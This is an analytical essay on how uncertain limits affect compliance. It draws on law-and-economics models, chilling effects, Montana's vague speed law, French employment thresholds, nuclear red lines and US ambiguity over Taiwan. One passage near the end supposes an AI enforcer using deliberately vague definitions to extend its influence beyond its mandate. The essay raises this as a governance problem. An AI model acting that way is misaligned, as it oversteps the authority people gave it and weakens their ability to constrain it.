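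A threat to let humanity die out would be even harder to believe. Carrying it out would kill those who had obeyed the rules along with the reckless, and would defeat the purpose of having an enforcer. Kuperman thinks outsiders could build a reputation for refusing by doing so repeatedly, but there would be no later cases after an extinction. The reckless party also couldn't cover a share of the loss. Any penalty would have to follow a successful rescue, or apply to smaller disasters that the enforcer could credibly leave to others.

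An enforcer that helped only when a danger was large enough would also give people who wanted its help a reason to let the danger grow. An Albanian negotiator recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would get no permanent foreign presence until it had passed a quota of 5,000 deaths.

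## How far people hold back from a limit they cannot see exactly

Finnish publishers turned down books that Moscow might well have tolerated, while Iran went almost up to Israel's red line. The two differed in what they stood to gain, how harsh a penalty they feared and how clearly they could see the limit. A model from the economics of law helps to separate these influences. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that people who are unsure where a limit lies may either stop short of it or go past it, even if they are purely rational and the limit is as likely to be looser than expected as stricter.

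### Two opposing incentives

One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks can set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad can increase its profit by running extra trains or spending less on devices that catch sparks, but either choice raises the risk of fire. Let *x* be the level of risk it chooses, *B*(*x*) its gain and *L*(*x*) the average harm to its neighbors.

The law requires "reasonable" care, and the railroad learns what a court considers reasonable only after it has chosen *x*. If the court finds *x* too high, the railroad must pay for all the harm, *L*(*x*). If *F*(*x*) is the probability of that finding, the railroad's average result is

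*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

Taking slightly more risk changes this result at the rate

*B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*),

where a prime marks how fast a quantity grows as *x* grows. The railroad gains a little more, pays a little more if the court rules against it, and becomes a little more likely to lose in court.

The best level for society, *x*\*, is the point where a further increase would add exactly as much harm as gain, so that *B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*). Putting *L*′ in place of *B*′ gives the railroad's incentive at that point:

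[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

The railroad will take more risk than is best for society if this is positive, and less if it is negative. The first part is the additional harm the railroad expects not to pay for, because the court may rule in its favor. The second part is the additional chance of losing, multiplied by the entire bill. That bill includes harm the railroad would have caused even at a permitted level of risk, so even a slight breach is expensive, and the railroad has a reason to stay well below the limit.

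Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which violators pay only for the harm beyond what the limit allows. A slight breach then costs almost nothing, so uncertainty about the limit no longer gives people a reason to stay well within it and can only encourage them to go too far.

### A laboratory near an uncertain limit

Suppose a laboratory grows a virus for vaccine research. Growing *x* units earns it *B*(*x*) = 10*x* − *x*²/2, in millions of euros, and the risk of an accidental release costs other people *L*(*x*) = *x*²/2 on average. With no law, the laboratory would grow 10 units, because beyond that its gain starts to fall. The best amount for society is 5 units, where a small increase would add to the gain and the harm at the same rate, 5 million euros per unit. If the laboratory knew that the limit was exactly 5, it would grow 5 units.

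Now suppose the laboratory knows only that the limit is probably near 5. Its beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 5. The standard deviation, or spread of the curve, measures the laboratory's uncertainty. The limit has about a two-in-three chance of being within one standard deviation of 5.

With a spread of 1, the laboratory's incentive at 5 units is 2.5 − 4.99 = −2.49, so it cuts back to its best choice of about 4.6 units. With a spread of 3, each additional unit raises the chance of liability much less, so the incentive becomes 2.5 − 1.66 = 0.84 and the laboratory grows about 5.3 units. The table gives its best choice for several spreads and four consequences of crossing the limit.

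| Spread | Pays for all the harm | Pays only for the excess harm | Pays a flat 100 | Loses the project's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

When the laboratory pays for all the harm, it holds back most at a spread of about 0.6. At a spread of about 2, the two incentives cancel and it grows exactly 5. Beyond that, it grows more. A little uncertainty makes the last units below the likely limit risky, so giving them up reduces the risk considerably. When the limit could be almost anywhere, giving up one unit reduces the risk very little, so the laboratory has little reason to hold back.

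In a laboratory experiment reported in *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016), participants overcomplied, choosing less than the best level, only when the limit's variability was low. As the variability increased, they eventually chose more than the best level. Even the smallest amount of variability made individual choices erratic, so the limit no longer coordinated people's behavior.

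The experiment is direct evidence that uncertainty can cause both errors. But participants chose a position on a sliding scale that displayed the payoffs, so they knew the odds and the stakes. A Chinese editor deciding whether to print an article knows neither. The result therefore supports the model's arithmetic better than it supports any estimate of how far a frightened person would hold back.

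Calfee and Craswell suggested that lawmakers could offset excessive caution by loosening the stated limit. In the example with a spread of 1, moving the center of the laboratory's beliefs from 5 to about 5.7 would raise its choice back to 5. An enforcer guarding against mass-casualty attacks could not do this with much confidence, because the looser limit would also apply to anyone who was not cautious.

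### What a harsher penalty adds

Economists have traditionally recommended raising penalties to make up for the violators who escape them, so that if half escape, the penalty doubles. Calfee and Craswell note that the idea goes back at least to Bentham, but it can be a mistake when people can lower their chance of punishment by holding back. With a spread of 1, doubling the laboratory's bill would cut the amount it grows from 4.6 to 4.1, although it was already growing too little. To get it to grow 5, the law would have to charge it only about two-thirds of the harm.

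The flat penalty of 100 is twice the most that the laboratory could earn, and it is the same for a slight breach as for a large one. With a spread of 1, the laboratory grows 3.1, more than a third below the likely limit, even though its chance of incurring the penalty is only about 3%. It grows 3.9 when the spread is 0.5, and 4.7 when the spread is 0.1. With a penalty this severe, the laboratory's caution depends mostly on how well it knows the limit.

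Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the laboratory's choice from 3.1 to 1.5 when the spread is 1, but only from 4.7 to 4.6 when the spread is 0.1. A severe penalty need not suppress much lawful research if everyone knows where the limit is. If they don't, a harsher penalty will suppress more, and the enforcer may never have to impose it.

A flat penalty can also be too small. With a spread of 1, Calfee and Craswell's formula gives a fine of about 12.5, which removes any incentive to move slightly up or down from 5. But the laboratory would do better to ignore the limit and grow 10. It would then earn 50 and pay the 12.5 fine, leaving 37.5, whereas staying at 5 would leave it only about 31 on average.

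### Stopping a project without punishing anyone

An enforcer might only shut down a project that crossed the limit. In the example, this is gentler than the flat penalty of 100. If the laboratory loses what the project would have earned but pays nothing else, its average result is [1 − *F*(*x*)]*B*(*x*), and with a spread of 1 the laboratory grows about 3.75.

That is still well below the 4.6 it would grow if it had to pay for the harm. The laboratory has about 30 million at stake, most of it from clearly lawful work, and could lose all of it by growing one unit too many. An enforcer that never fined or jailed anyone could therefore still cause considerable overcompliance. A more valuable project would not necessarily make the laboratory more cautious. If every amount of work earned twice as much, the laboratory would still grow about 3.75, because the gain from going further would double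 along with the loss from being stopped.

The overcompliance would disappear if the enforcer stopped only the excess. If the laboratory kept everything it earned up to the limit, it would have nothing to lose by continuing until the enforcer stopped it, however uncertain the limit was. But many more people would then reach the limit, and the enforcer would have to stop each of them in time. That may be acceptable when the danger grows gradually, as with the size of a stockpile, but it is much less attractive when a single step too far could release a virus.

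Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, studied the case in which violators lose only their gain. This is common in tax law, where a company may arrange a sale to qualify for an exemption worth $100 million and lose the exemption if it misjudges a vague requirement. His simulations suggest that clearer law generally leads to more compliance and larger private gains.

The same holds in the laboratory example. As the spread falls from 3 to 1 to 0.1, the laboratory's chance of staying within the limit rises from 64% to 89% to more than 99%, and its average gain rises from 20 to 27 to 36. It also does the most research at a spread of 0.1. When the limit is vague, a laboratory can give up permitted work and still run a large risk of a violation.

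Raskolnikov objects to Calfee and Craswell's approach because it compares people's behavior with a social optimum that usually nobody can calculate. There is no accepted theory of the best level of corporate tax, for example, so nobody can say whether a vague tax rule makes companies too cautious by that measure. The same problem would arise with most of what an enforcer of last resort might prohibit. But people can still be too cautious relative to the limit itself, and this matters for self-government whether or not the limit is in the best place.

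Raskolnikov also thinks that legal advice makes companies bolder over time. Lawyers tend to converge on a common reading of a vague rule, and clients press them to accept cheaper and cheaper ways of complying. Finnish editors, by contrast, had become more cautious. Raskolnikov argues from incentives and does not measure how fast companies become bolder. If he is right, companies that can pay for good lawyers might gradually approach an enforcer's limit, while small laboratories without them keep their distance.

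### When uncertainty harms firms

An uncertain limit can hurt a company even if the company doesn't change its behavior. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov asked how different kinds of uncertainty affect firms that care only about their average results. Their example is a livestock farm that must get a permit under the US Clean Water Act if regulators decide it is a "significant contributor" of pollutants. The farm can reduce this risk by capturing more of its waste, but it doesn't know how much is enough.

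Suppose the farm captures 60% of its waste and would pay $1 million for every percentage point it falls short of the requirement. If regulators are equally likely to require 50% or 70%, its average penalty is $5 million. If they are equally likely to require 40% or 80%, the average requirement is still 60%, but the average penalty doubles to $10 million, because the farm pays more when the requirement is strict and gets no reward for exceeding a lenient one.

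Penalties that grow with the violation have this effect. So does what Baker and Raskolnikov call targeted enforcement, in which regulators are more likely to pursue serious violations than slight ones. The farm can respond by capturing a little more or less, but this recovers only a small part of the loss because the farm had already chosen its best level.

Uncertainty about facts, such as how accurately an inspector measures waste, does the same harm as uncertainty about the law. But a firm that cares only about averages loses nothing when the chance of an inspection or the size of a fine varies for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Firms can even gain from vague law if they act only after a cautious regulator approves, because they benefit when the regulator reads the law leniently and lose no more from a very strict reading than from a slightly too strict one.

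Many companies seem to dislike vague rules. The two law professors cite an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions in their summary of the paper, published under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Three-quarters of the businesses said they would pay higher taxes for more clarity about which kinds of tax planning were acceptable. Their answers did not commit them to paying, so the survey is better evidence that they disliked the uncertainty than of how much they would have paid to end it.

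An enforcer of last resort would probably respond more forcefully to more serious violations, and with good reason. But vague limits would burden the governments and firms that came near them, including those that did not change their plans.

### Reasons for further caution

In the model, the laboratory is risk-neutral, meaning it regards a 1% chance of losing 100 million as no worse than a certain loss of 1 million. Few laboratories could be risk-neutral about a penalty that would close them. Calfee and Craswell prove in an appendix that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to hold back when violators pay for all the harm.

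The bell curve also assumes that the laboratory can put odds on where the limit lies. If the enforcer had never acted, the laboratory would have little basis for those odds. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose the laboratory cannot tell whether its beliefs should center on 4, 5 or 6, and plans for the worst case, 4. With a flat penalty of 100 and a spread of 1, it grows 2.2 instead of 3.1.

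Organizations also hold back because the people who make their decisions do not receive all the gains. A manager may lose their job over a violation but not be blamed for a discovery the laboratory failed to make. If a manager receives a tenth of the project's gain but would bear the whole penalty of 100, they will choose as if the penalty were 1,000. With a spread of 1, this again reduces the laboratory's work from 3.1 to 2.2. A manager who received none of the gain would have no reason to approve any of the work.

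The model also has only one laboratory, whereas people differ in what a limit costs them. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty worsens incentives for people with middling costs but improves them for people at the extremes. An average across laboratories could therefore hide serious overcompliance by some.

Finally, the laboratory experiments do not measure what other people lose when someone holds back. Legal scholars have long worried about this kind of loss in the case of speech. In 1964 the US Supreme Court ruled against an Alabama libel law that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of everything they said. The court reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", and that even those who were right might keep quiet because they doubted that they could prove it or feared the cost of trying.

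Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, developed this idea into what became the leading legal theory of chilling effects. Because courts make mistakes, even speakers who know that their words are lawful must allow for the chance that a court will rule against them, and for the cost of defending themselves. As Penney (2022) recounts in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Schauer treated the problem as a branch of decision theory, in which a rational person weighs the risks before speaking. Schauer also distinguished deterring unlawful conduct, which is the purpose of a law, from deterring lawful speech.

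Penney objects that this account leaves out the pressure to conform. That is a fair criticism of Schauer's psychology and equally of the laboratory model, which includes no neighbors or colleagues. But the loss to others does not depend on why a speaker keeps quiet. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt official may sell a few more copies, while the whole public benefits from the official's removal. The newspaper alone bears the penalty if it loses a libel case, so it can publish too little even when it weighs its own risks perfectly.

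In the example with a flat penalty of 100 and a spread of 1, the laboratory's caution costs society about 3.5 million, after subtracting the harm from accidents that it prevents. Now suppose that each unit of research is also worth 2 million to future patients, who pay the laboratory nothing. Stopping at 3.1 instead of 5 then costs society about 7.3 million, but the laboratory still stops at 3.1 because it doesn't count the patients' gain.

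## Clear rules, flexible standards and limits left vague on purpose

The laboratory in the last example would have done more research if it had known exactly where the limit was, but somebody has to work out where to set it. Lawmakers can do this before people act or leave it to a court afterwards. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow used this timing to distinguish rules from standards. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, illustrates the distinction with driving. A ban on exceeding 50 miles an hour is a rule because drivers can know its content before they set out, whereas a ban on excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

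A rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the matter first, but it is cheaper to obey and enforce. If a rule costs €2 million more to write and saves €10,000 each time someone has to find out what the law requires, it pays for itself after 200 such occasions. It therefore makes sense to write rules for common activities such as driving and standards for situations that may never recur.

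Kaplow also argued, contrary to the common view, that rules can be at least as subtle as standards. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* explains that a court applying a standard to one case has little reason to study every detail, because its work may not help with any other case. But lawmakers may find it worthwhile to refine a rule that will govern thousands of cases.

How much effort a clear rule saves over a standard depends on how often people need to know the limit, not on how often someone violates it. Wars and mass-casualty attacks are rare, but thousands of laboratories, factories and armies would have to plan around the limits set by an enforcer of last resort every year, so the rarity of violations doesn't by itself favor a standard. A superintelligent AI could probably write detailed rules with little effort, but people would still have to learn them before the detail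 could help.

### "Reasonable and proper" in Montana

In 1995 Montana abolished its numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Its law, usually summarized as "reasonable and prudent", told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". They had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead.

At about eight o'clock on a Sunday morning in March 1996, Rudy Stanko passed a highway patrol officer and drove on at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and nearly empty, and his sports car was almost new. The officer followed him for eight miles, then gave him a ticket because the road was narrow, hilly and winding. Two juries convicted him.

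Stanko appealed, and in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as unconstitutionally vague. The officer had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable, and the state's attorney general could not name one either. When a judge asked him how fast a person could drive a new car on a clear day and a dry road with little traffic and be sure of obeying the law, he replied that it would depend on the place and ultimately on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the state's roads, and each used their own judgment.

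The court objected that drivers had no fair notice of what was illegal, and that officers and juries were making policy case by case. It also pointed out that finding a safe speed for a stretch of road means calculating sight and stopping distances. Highway engineers normally do this and then put up a sign. Kaplow's argument about frequency applies here because one engineer can do the calculation for everyone who drives that stretch.

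The decision was four to three, according to Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. By the following spring Montana had a limit of 75 miles an hour on its interstate highways, day and night.

Speeds rose under Montana's vague law and deaths rose slightly, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*, which also described residents who wanted more regulation because they found enforcement confusing. The head of the state's traffic safety bureau said the law had been like an invitation to come to Montana and see how fast a vehicle could go, Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported. In 1997, 265 people died on the state's roads, the most since the early 1980s.

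One bad year is weak evidence that the law caused deaths, but the higher speeds fit the laboratory model. If a limit could be almost anywhere and the penalty is modest, people have little reason to hold back. Stanko testified that he drove with extra care because he knew the officer was behind him. He seems to have taken the standard seriously but disagreed with the officer about what it required.

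### Forty-nine employees in France

A precise limit changes behavior too, mostly among people close to it. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they must set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council that represents the staff and has a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law. France has more firms with about 46 to 49 employees than this pattern predicts, and the number drops sharply at 50. At larger sizes, the number again falls at the usual rate but stays below what the original pattern would predict.

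Garicano and colleagues used the shape of this break to estimate that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor for larger firms. They estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the larger figure comes from unemployment, because French wages do not fall enough to offset the extra cost of employing people. It also includes the output lost when firms far above the threshold hire fewer workers. The estimate therefore measures the burden of the duties rather than the harm from having a sharp line. The line itself mainly affects firms that would otherwise have grown a little past 49 employees. A firm with 20 can be sure the duties don't apply to it, so it has no need to stay smaller to avoid them.

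Some of the bunching may come from firms under-reporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the size of each firm from payroll records, which are hard to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. At the threshold, the share of firms under-reporting their workforce rose from about 50% to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they reported 49.

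Reporting a wrong headcount on a tax return was fairly safe because it carried no tax penalty. The reported number was also often the only one a trade union could look up to see which firms should have a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from around 25% to 60% once the reported number passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data and found a less distinct jump. They argued that their estimate was still sound because it depended mainly on the smaller number of firms above the threshold, not on the spike just below it. This only partly answers the problem, because a firm that evades the duties does not pay their full cost.

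The threshold of 50 was a clear number, but it was less clear how to count toward it. The labor code used full-time equivalents, month by month, and its duties applied to firms that had been above the threshold for at least 12 months in the previous three years. A numerical limit is no clearer than the measurement it depends on. An enforcer that could count for itself would not be fooled by false paperwork, but many companies would still bunch just below the limit. If it limited fermentation plants to 1,000 liters, many companies would build plants of 990 liters. This would do no harm if the limit had been set low enough, and a company planning a 200-liter plant could ignore the limit.

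### When uncertainty improves a standard

A single limit will be too strict for some people and too lax for others. Ryan Bubb and Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci argue in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that leaving people unsure of the limit can reduce this problem. In their model, people differ in how much it costs them to take care. If each unit of care costs someone *c*, and *x* units reduce the average harm from accidents to 1/*x*, the total cost is

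*cx* + 1/*x*,

which is lowest when *x* is 1/√*c*. A court cannot see anyone's costs, so it requires everyone to take the care that suits an average person, whose *c* is 1. That level of care is also 1. Anyone who takes less must pay for the accidents they cause.

If everyone knows the requirement, nearly everyone takes exactly 1 unit. Careful people gain nothing by doing more, and only those whose costs are over four times the average would rather pay for the accidents. Now suppose people know only that the requirement is probably near 1, and their beliefs about it follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The table applies the model's formulas to three people.

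| Cost of care | Best level of care | Choice under a known standard | Choice under an uncertain standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2.25 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.62 |

When the standard is uncertain, people no longer know exactly how much care will protect them from liability. Those with low costs of care then take more of it to be safe, and those with high costs take less. Across the model's whole population, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents, a moderate amount lowers it almost to the minimum, and a great deal raises it again. An enforcer would need to know roughly how uncertain people were to be confident of getting the benefit.

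People may also guess what a standard means from their own circumstances. Someone who finds it easy to take care tends to think most people do, and so expects a court to demand a lot, while someone who finds it hard expects leniency. Each person's mistake about the law then brings them closer to what is best for them.

The same habit can do harm when a standard refers to abnormal danger. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci acknowledge that people who do dangerous work may regard its danger as normal. If an enforcer prohibited "threatening" troop movements, a general who moved 100,000 soldiers every spring might think this was routine, while a country with a small army might worry that moving 5,000 would count as threatening. The standard would then restrain the country with the small army instead of the one with the large army.

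Lang's argument for uncertainty is about whether people act at all. The European Union restricts agreements such as exclusive dealing, but exempts them if the companies' market shares are below 30%. A company knows its own share but not how the European Commission will define the market or measure sales. Suppose the penalty is €10 million. A company with a 25% share thinks there is a 20% chance the Commission will put it above the threshold, so it signs an agreement only if the gain exceeds €2 million. A company with a 35% share thinks the chance is 80%, so it signs only if the gain exceeds €8 million.

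If everyone could measure market shares exactly, the smaller company would sign for any gain, and the larger one would not sign even for €9 million. Uncertainty about market shares discourages agreements of little value just below the threshold and allows some very valuable ones just above it. Lang shows that this can make society better off if the authority has put the threshold in the right place. The authority needs uncertainty to screen agreements only because it cannot observe or infer what they are worth to the companies.

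This reasoning suits market shares much better than catastrophes. An enforcer should be least willing to encourage risk-taking by the governments with the most to gain from an invasion. Private gain is also a poor measure of value, because a vaccine study may earn a laboratory very little and still save many patients. Lang's screen would stop that study before it stopped a lucrative but useless one. Both arguments depend on the enforcer's ignorance. An AI that knew each laboratory's circumstances could set a suitable limit for each one in advance, but it would have to learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

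### Small steps toward a red line

With a clear limit, an adversary also knows how far it can go. Altman and Miller examined red lines against nuclear proliferation, which a state might draw at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. They asked how a government could exploit each line's weaknesses to advance its program while limiting the punishment. A ban on testing, for instance, allows an untested bomb. A ban on building a bomb allows everything up to the final assembly, which inspectors may find hard to see. A ban on enrichment is easier to check, but it forbids something many countries do for peaceful reasons.

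An adversary can also cross a line quickly or secretly and leave the enforcer to choose between accepting the result and fighting to reverse it. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that he would not tolerate Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev was already sending them in secret, and expected to get past this fairly clear limit by revealing them only once they were in place.

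A vague limit would not have solved that problem and could have made it worse, because small advances work best where the enforcer and its allies cannot agree on whether anyone has broken the limit. Montana's officers had the same difficulty, since a driver could always argue that 85 miles per hour was reasonable.

Kennedy made a clear demand but was somewhat vague about what he would do if Khrushchev refused it. His advisers had agreed privately that the United States would bomb any site that shot down an American reconnaissance plane. When a Soviet missile shot one down over Cuba on October 27, Kennedy held back, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Because Kennedy had not announced the plan, he could wait without breaking a public promise. Khrushchev had been much more exact during the crises over Berlin. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), he told the American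 banker and former official John McCloy that he would answer one new division in Germany with two.

Vague consequences harm lawful activity much less than a vague limit does. When the laboratory in the model knew the limit almost exactly, it hardly reacted to a much harsher penalty. An enforcer could therefore announce which troop movements it would stop without saying how. Planners would know what was permitted, but an attacker could not tell which defenses to prepare.

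### Leaving Taiwan and China to guess

American policy leaves unclear whether the United States would fight to defend Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells weapons to Taiwan but has not been bound to defend it since their defense treaty ended in 1980. This is the best-known example of strategic ambiguity, in which an enforcer is deliberately vague about what would make it act.

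In February 2025 a reporter asked President Trump whether it was his policy that China would never take Taiwan by force while he was in office. He replied that he never commented on that. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that what China did about Taiwan was up to its leader, Xi Jinping, but that he had told Xi he would be very unhappy if China moved against it. Two senior defense officials in his administration, Elbridge Colby and Pete Hegseth, have sounded firmer. *Threading the Needle* discusses their comments about preparing to "fight and win, decisively" in a crisis with China over the island. These comments also leave open whether the United States would fight, because preparing for a war does not commit it to entering one.

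*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* offers an explanation for such a policy. If the United States declared itself neutral, China might attack. If it guaranteed Taiwan's safety, Taiwan might spend less on its own defense, which is another case of moral hazard. In the model, an ambiguous policy deters best because China acts as if the United States would intervene, while Taiwan acts as if it would not.

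A known risk could not produce both reactions. Suppose China would attack if it thought the chance of American help was below 50%, and Taiwan would pay for strong defenses only if it thought the same. If everyone knew that the chance was 60%, China would hold back but Taiwan would economize on defense. At 40%, Taiwan would arm but China would attack. Now suppose everyone knows only that the chance is between 20% and 80%, and both governments plan for the worst. China then assumes 80% and holds back, while Taiwan assumes 20% and arms.

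The result depends on both governments being pessimistic. Bosnia's leaders had no firm promise of rescue in 1992 either, but they counted on being rescued. If China's leaders were equally hopeful that the United States would hesitate, ambiguity would encourage the attack it was supposed to prevent. The long peace in the Taiwan Strait is consistent with the model, but China may also have refrained because an invasion would be difficult and expensive even without American opposition.

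A weaker country can also use vagueness. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that refuses inspections, so a big power cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. The doubt offers some protection, which gives the small power less reason to acquire real weapons. But it also hides information and can lead to harmful mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström add in their summary of the paper that ambiguity does not always protect the small country from attack. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, and after the United States invaded in 2003, it turned out to have no such weapons.

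A bluff of this kind would not fool an enforcer that could see inside every arsenal, but it could still fool a country's neighbors if the enforcer kept what it knew secret. A small country might then keep hinting at weapons it did not have, and its neighbors might spend heavily preparing for them.

### Why an enforcer might want to be vague

An enforcer with limited means can use vague rules to deter more people than it could punish. Suppose a government can close only ten of the country's 100 newspapers, and every editor would rather drop a story than run a 10% risk of closure. If the government bans ten particular stories, ten editors drop them and the other 90 publish what they like. If it says only that "harmful" stories will lead to closures, all 100 editors may hold back, and it might not have to close any newspapers. The Chinese Communist Party jails only a tiny share of the country's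 journalists, but its vague prohibitions restrain many of the others, whether or not it intended this.

An enforcer that could always carry out its threats would not need to ration punishment, since it could stop every violator. But its authority could still be much narrower than its power. Suppose an AI had a mandate to stop wars but not to regulate arms sales, and thought that certain sales made war more likely. It could discourage those sales without exceeding its mandate by being vague about what it counted as preparing for war. American officials did something similar when they used export controls to weaken encryption at home, although their limit was precise. More power would not remove the temptation to do this. Either the AI would have to not want more influence, or someone else would have to be able to make it define what counts as preparing for war.

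Vagueness can also spare an enforcer the embarrassment of not acting. If the United States had promised to defend Taiwan and then decided that a war with China was too dangerous, its other allies would have reason to doubt its promises to them. They would have less reason for doubt if it had never made the promise. An enforcer that can stop any attack at little risk to itself should mostly lack this motive, because it would seldom have a reason to let a violation pass. It might still hold back if intervening would kill more people than the attack, for example when the attackers had taken a city hostage. It could announce this exception in advance, but that might encourage hostage-taking.

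People would still want to keep discretion even if the enforcer never failed. Nobody can list every way of killing large numbers of people, and a list of prohibited microbes would not include one designed the following year. Publishing an exact list could also be dangerous in biology, because attackers would learn from it which changes make a virus worse. A very capable AI would foresee more of these cases than human lawmakers could, but the people who wrote its mandate would not, so they might sensibly give it some room for judgment.

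Moral hazard would also remain, however strong the enforcer was. People are more likely to neglect their own defenses when their protector is dependable, so a perfect enforcer would have more reason than the United States to leave them unsure whether it would protect them. It could not do so honestly if its mandate required it to stop every war. It would also have to accept the risk that some government might see the uncertainty as a chance to attack.

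An enforcer can keep its discretion without leaving everyone uncertain. When a new danger appears, it can add the danger to a published rule and stop only what people do after that. This would be risky for an enforcer that was slow to notice or respond to dangers, because someone could do great harm before the change took effect. An enforcer that could watch closely and intervene within hours would have much less need to keep its limits vague. For dangers too sudden even for that, it could keep a narrow emergency power and publish its reasons whenever it used that power.

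## Asking permission in advance: safe harbors, rulings and no-action letters

Even a clear published rule can leave people unsure how it applies to their own plans. Some authorities let them find out before they act. A safe harbor is conduct that an authority describes in advance and guarantees to treat as permitted. An advance ruling applies the law to one person's plan. In a no-action letter, a regulator's staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a plan described to them.

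### Three requests

Suppose a magazine publisher wants to change how it accounts for unsold copies that shops return. American businesses need consent from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to change an accounting method. But the IRS consents automatically to a published list of changes, and its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) includes one for returned magazines. The publisher files a form, pays no fee and can go ahead without an individual ruling. Any business that meets the conditions may rely on the consent, though officials can check later whether it met them.

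When a company spins off a division as a separate firm owned by its shareholders, both the company and the shareholders may owe tax if the spin-off fails to qualify as tax-free. The company can ask the IRS for an advance ruling, called a letter ruling. It must explain its business reasons, supply its contracts and declare under penalty of perjury that the facts are complete. The standard fee is $43,700, according to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1*, but applicants with incomes below $400,000 pay $3,450.

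An official contacts the company within 21 days and, when possible, tells it how the IRS is likely to rule. According to a 1999 source, the formal ruling usually took three to six months, and up to a year in difficult cases, though some corporate requests now qualify for a faster track. The ruling protects only the company and its shareholders. The IRS can revoke a ruling it decides was wrong, but it generally won't do so retroactively if the law has not changed and the company described its plan accurately and relied on the ruling in good faith.

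No-action letters come from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting unless the company has one of several listed grounds for excluding it, such as interference with ordinary business. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the staff to agree that it had a legal basis and to promise no enforcement action, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The SEC charged no fee. Companies had to write at least 80 days before filing their final meeting documents, and the staff tried to reply before those documents were printed.

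The staff's answer did not bind the courts, and a shareholder could still sue. But Gerber and Gim (2026) write in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* that companies, investors and the firms that advise investors on voting all accepted the staff's answer. A company with a no-action letter could exclude a proposal without damaging its reputation.

### Why taxpayers seldom ask

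Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted only 1,436 letter rulings in 2007, a year in which taxpayers filed 79,479 appeals within the IRS and 30,869 court cases. The comparison is rough, since many disputes are about facts that no ruling could have settled. Still, the number is low for a procedure that tax scholars called indispensable. Givati argues that few taxpayers request rulings because asking usually weakens their position.

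Requesting a ruling draws the IRS's attention, because it examines every request but audited only about 1% of individual tax returns in 2007. Large companies in some industries could expect an audit anyway, but an auditor might overlook a doubtful item that a request would reveal. Requests also go to specialists in the national office, who make fewer mistakes than local auditors. Taxpayers benefit from officials' mistakes because they can keep quiet about errors in their favor and appeal those that hurt them. The IRS also publishes its rulings and has to treat similar taxpayers alike, so a generous ruling may cost it revenue from many people, while a generous audit decision stays private.

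Asking can also weaken a taxpayer's bargaining position. In Givati's example, a deal would earn $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and a court would choose the higher figure with probability 0.8, so the average tax after a lawsuit is

0.2 × 20,000 + 0.8 × 80,000 = $68,000.

The taxpayer could instead make a different deal worth $40,000 after tax. If the IRS rules in advance that the tax on the first deal is $80,000, the taxpayer switches to the other deal, because making the first deal and suing would leave only $32,000 on average. But if the taxpayer has already made the first deal, suing is better than accepting the $20,000 left after the higher tax. An agency that fears losing in court and setting a precedent may then concede. It has no reason to concede in an advance ruling, because it knows the taxpayer would not sue.

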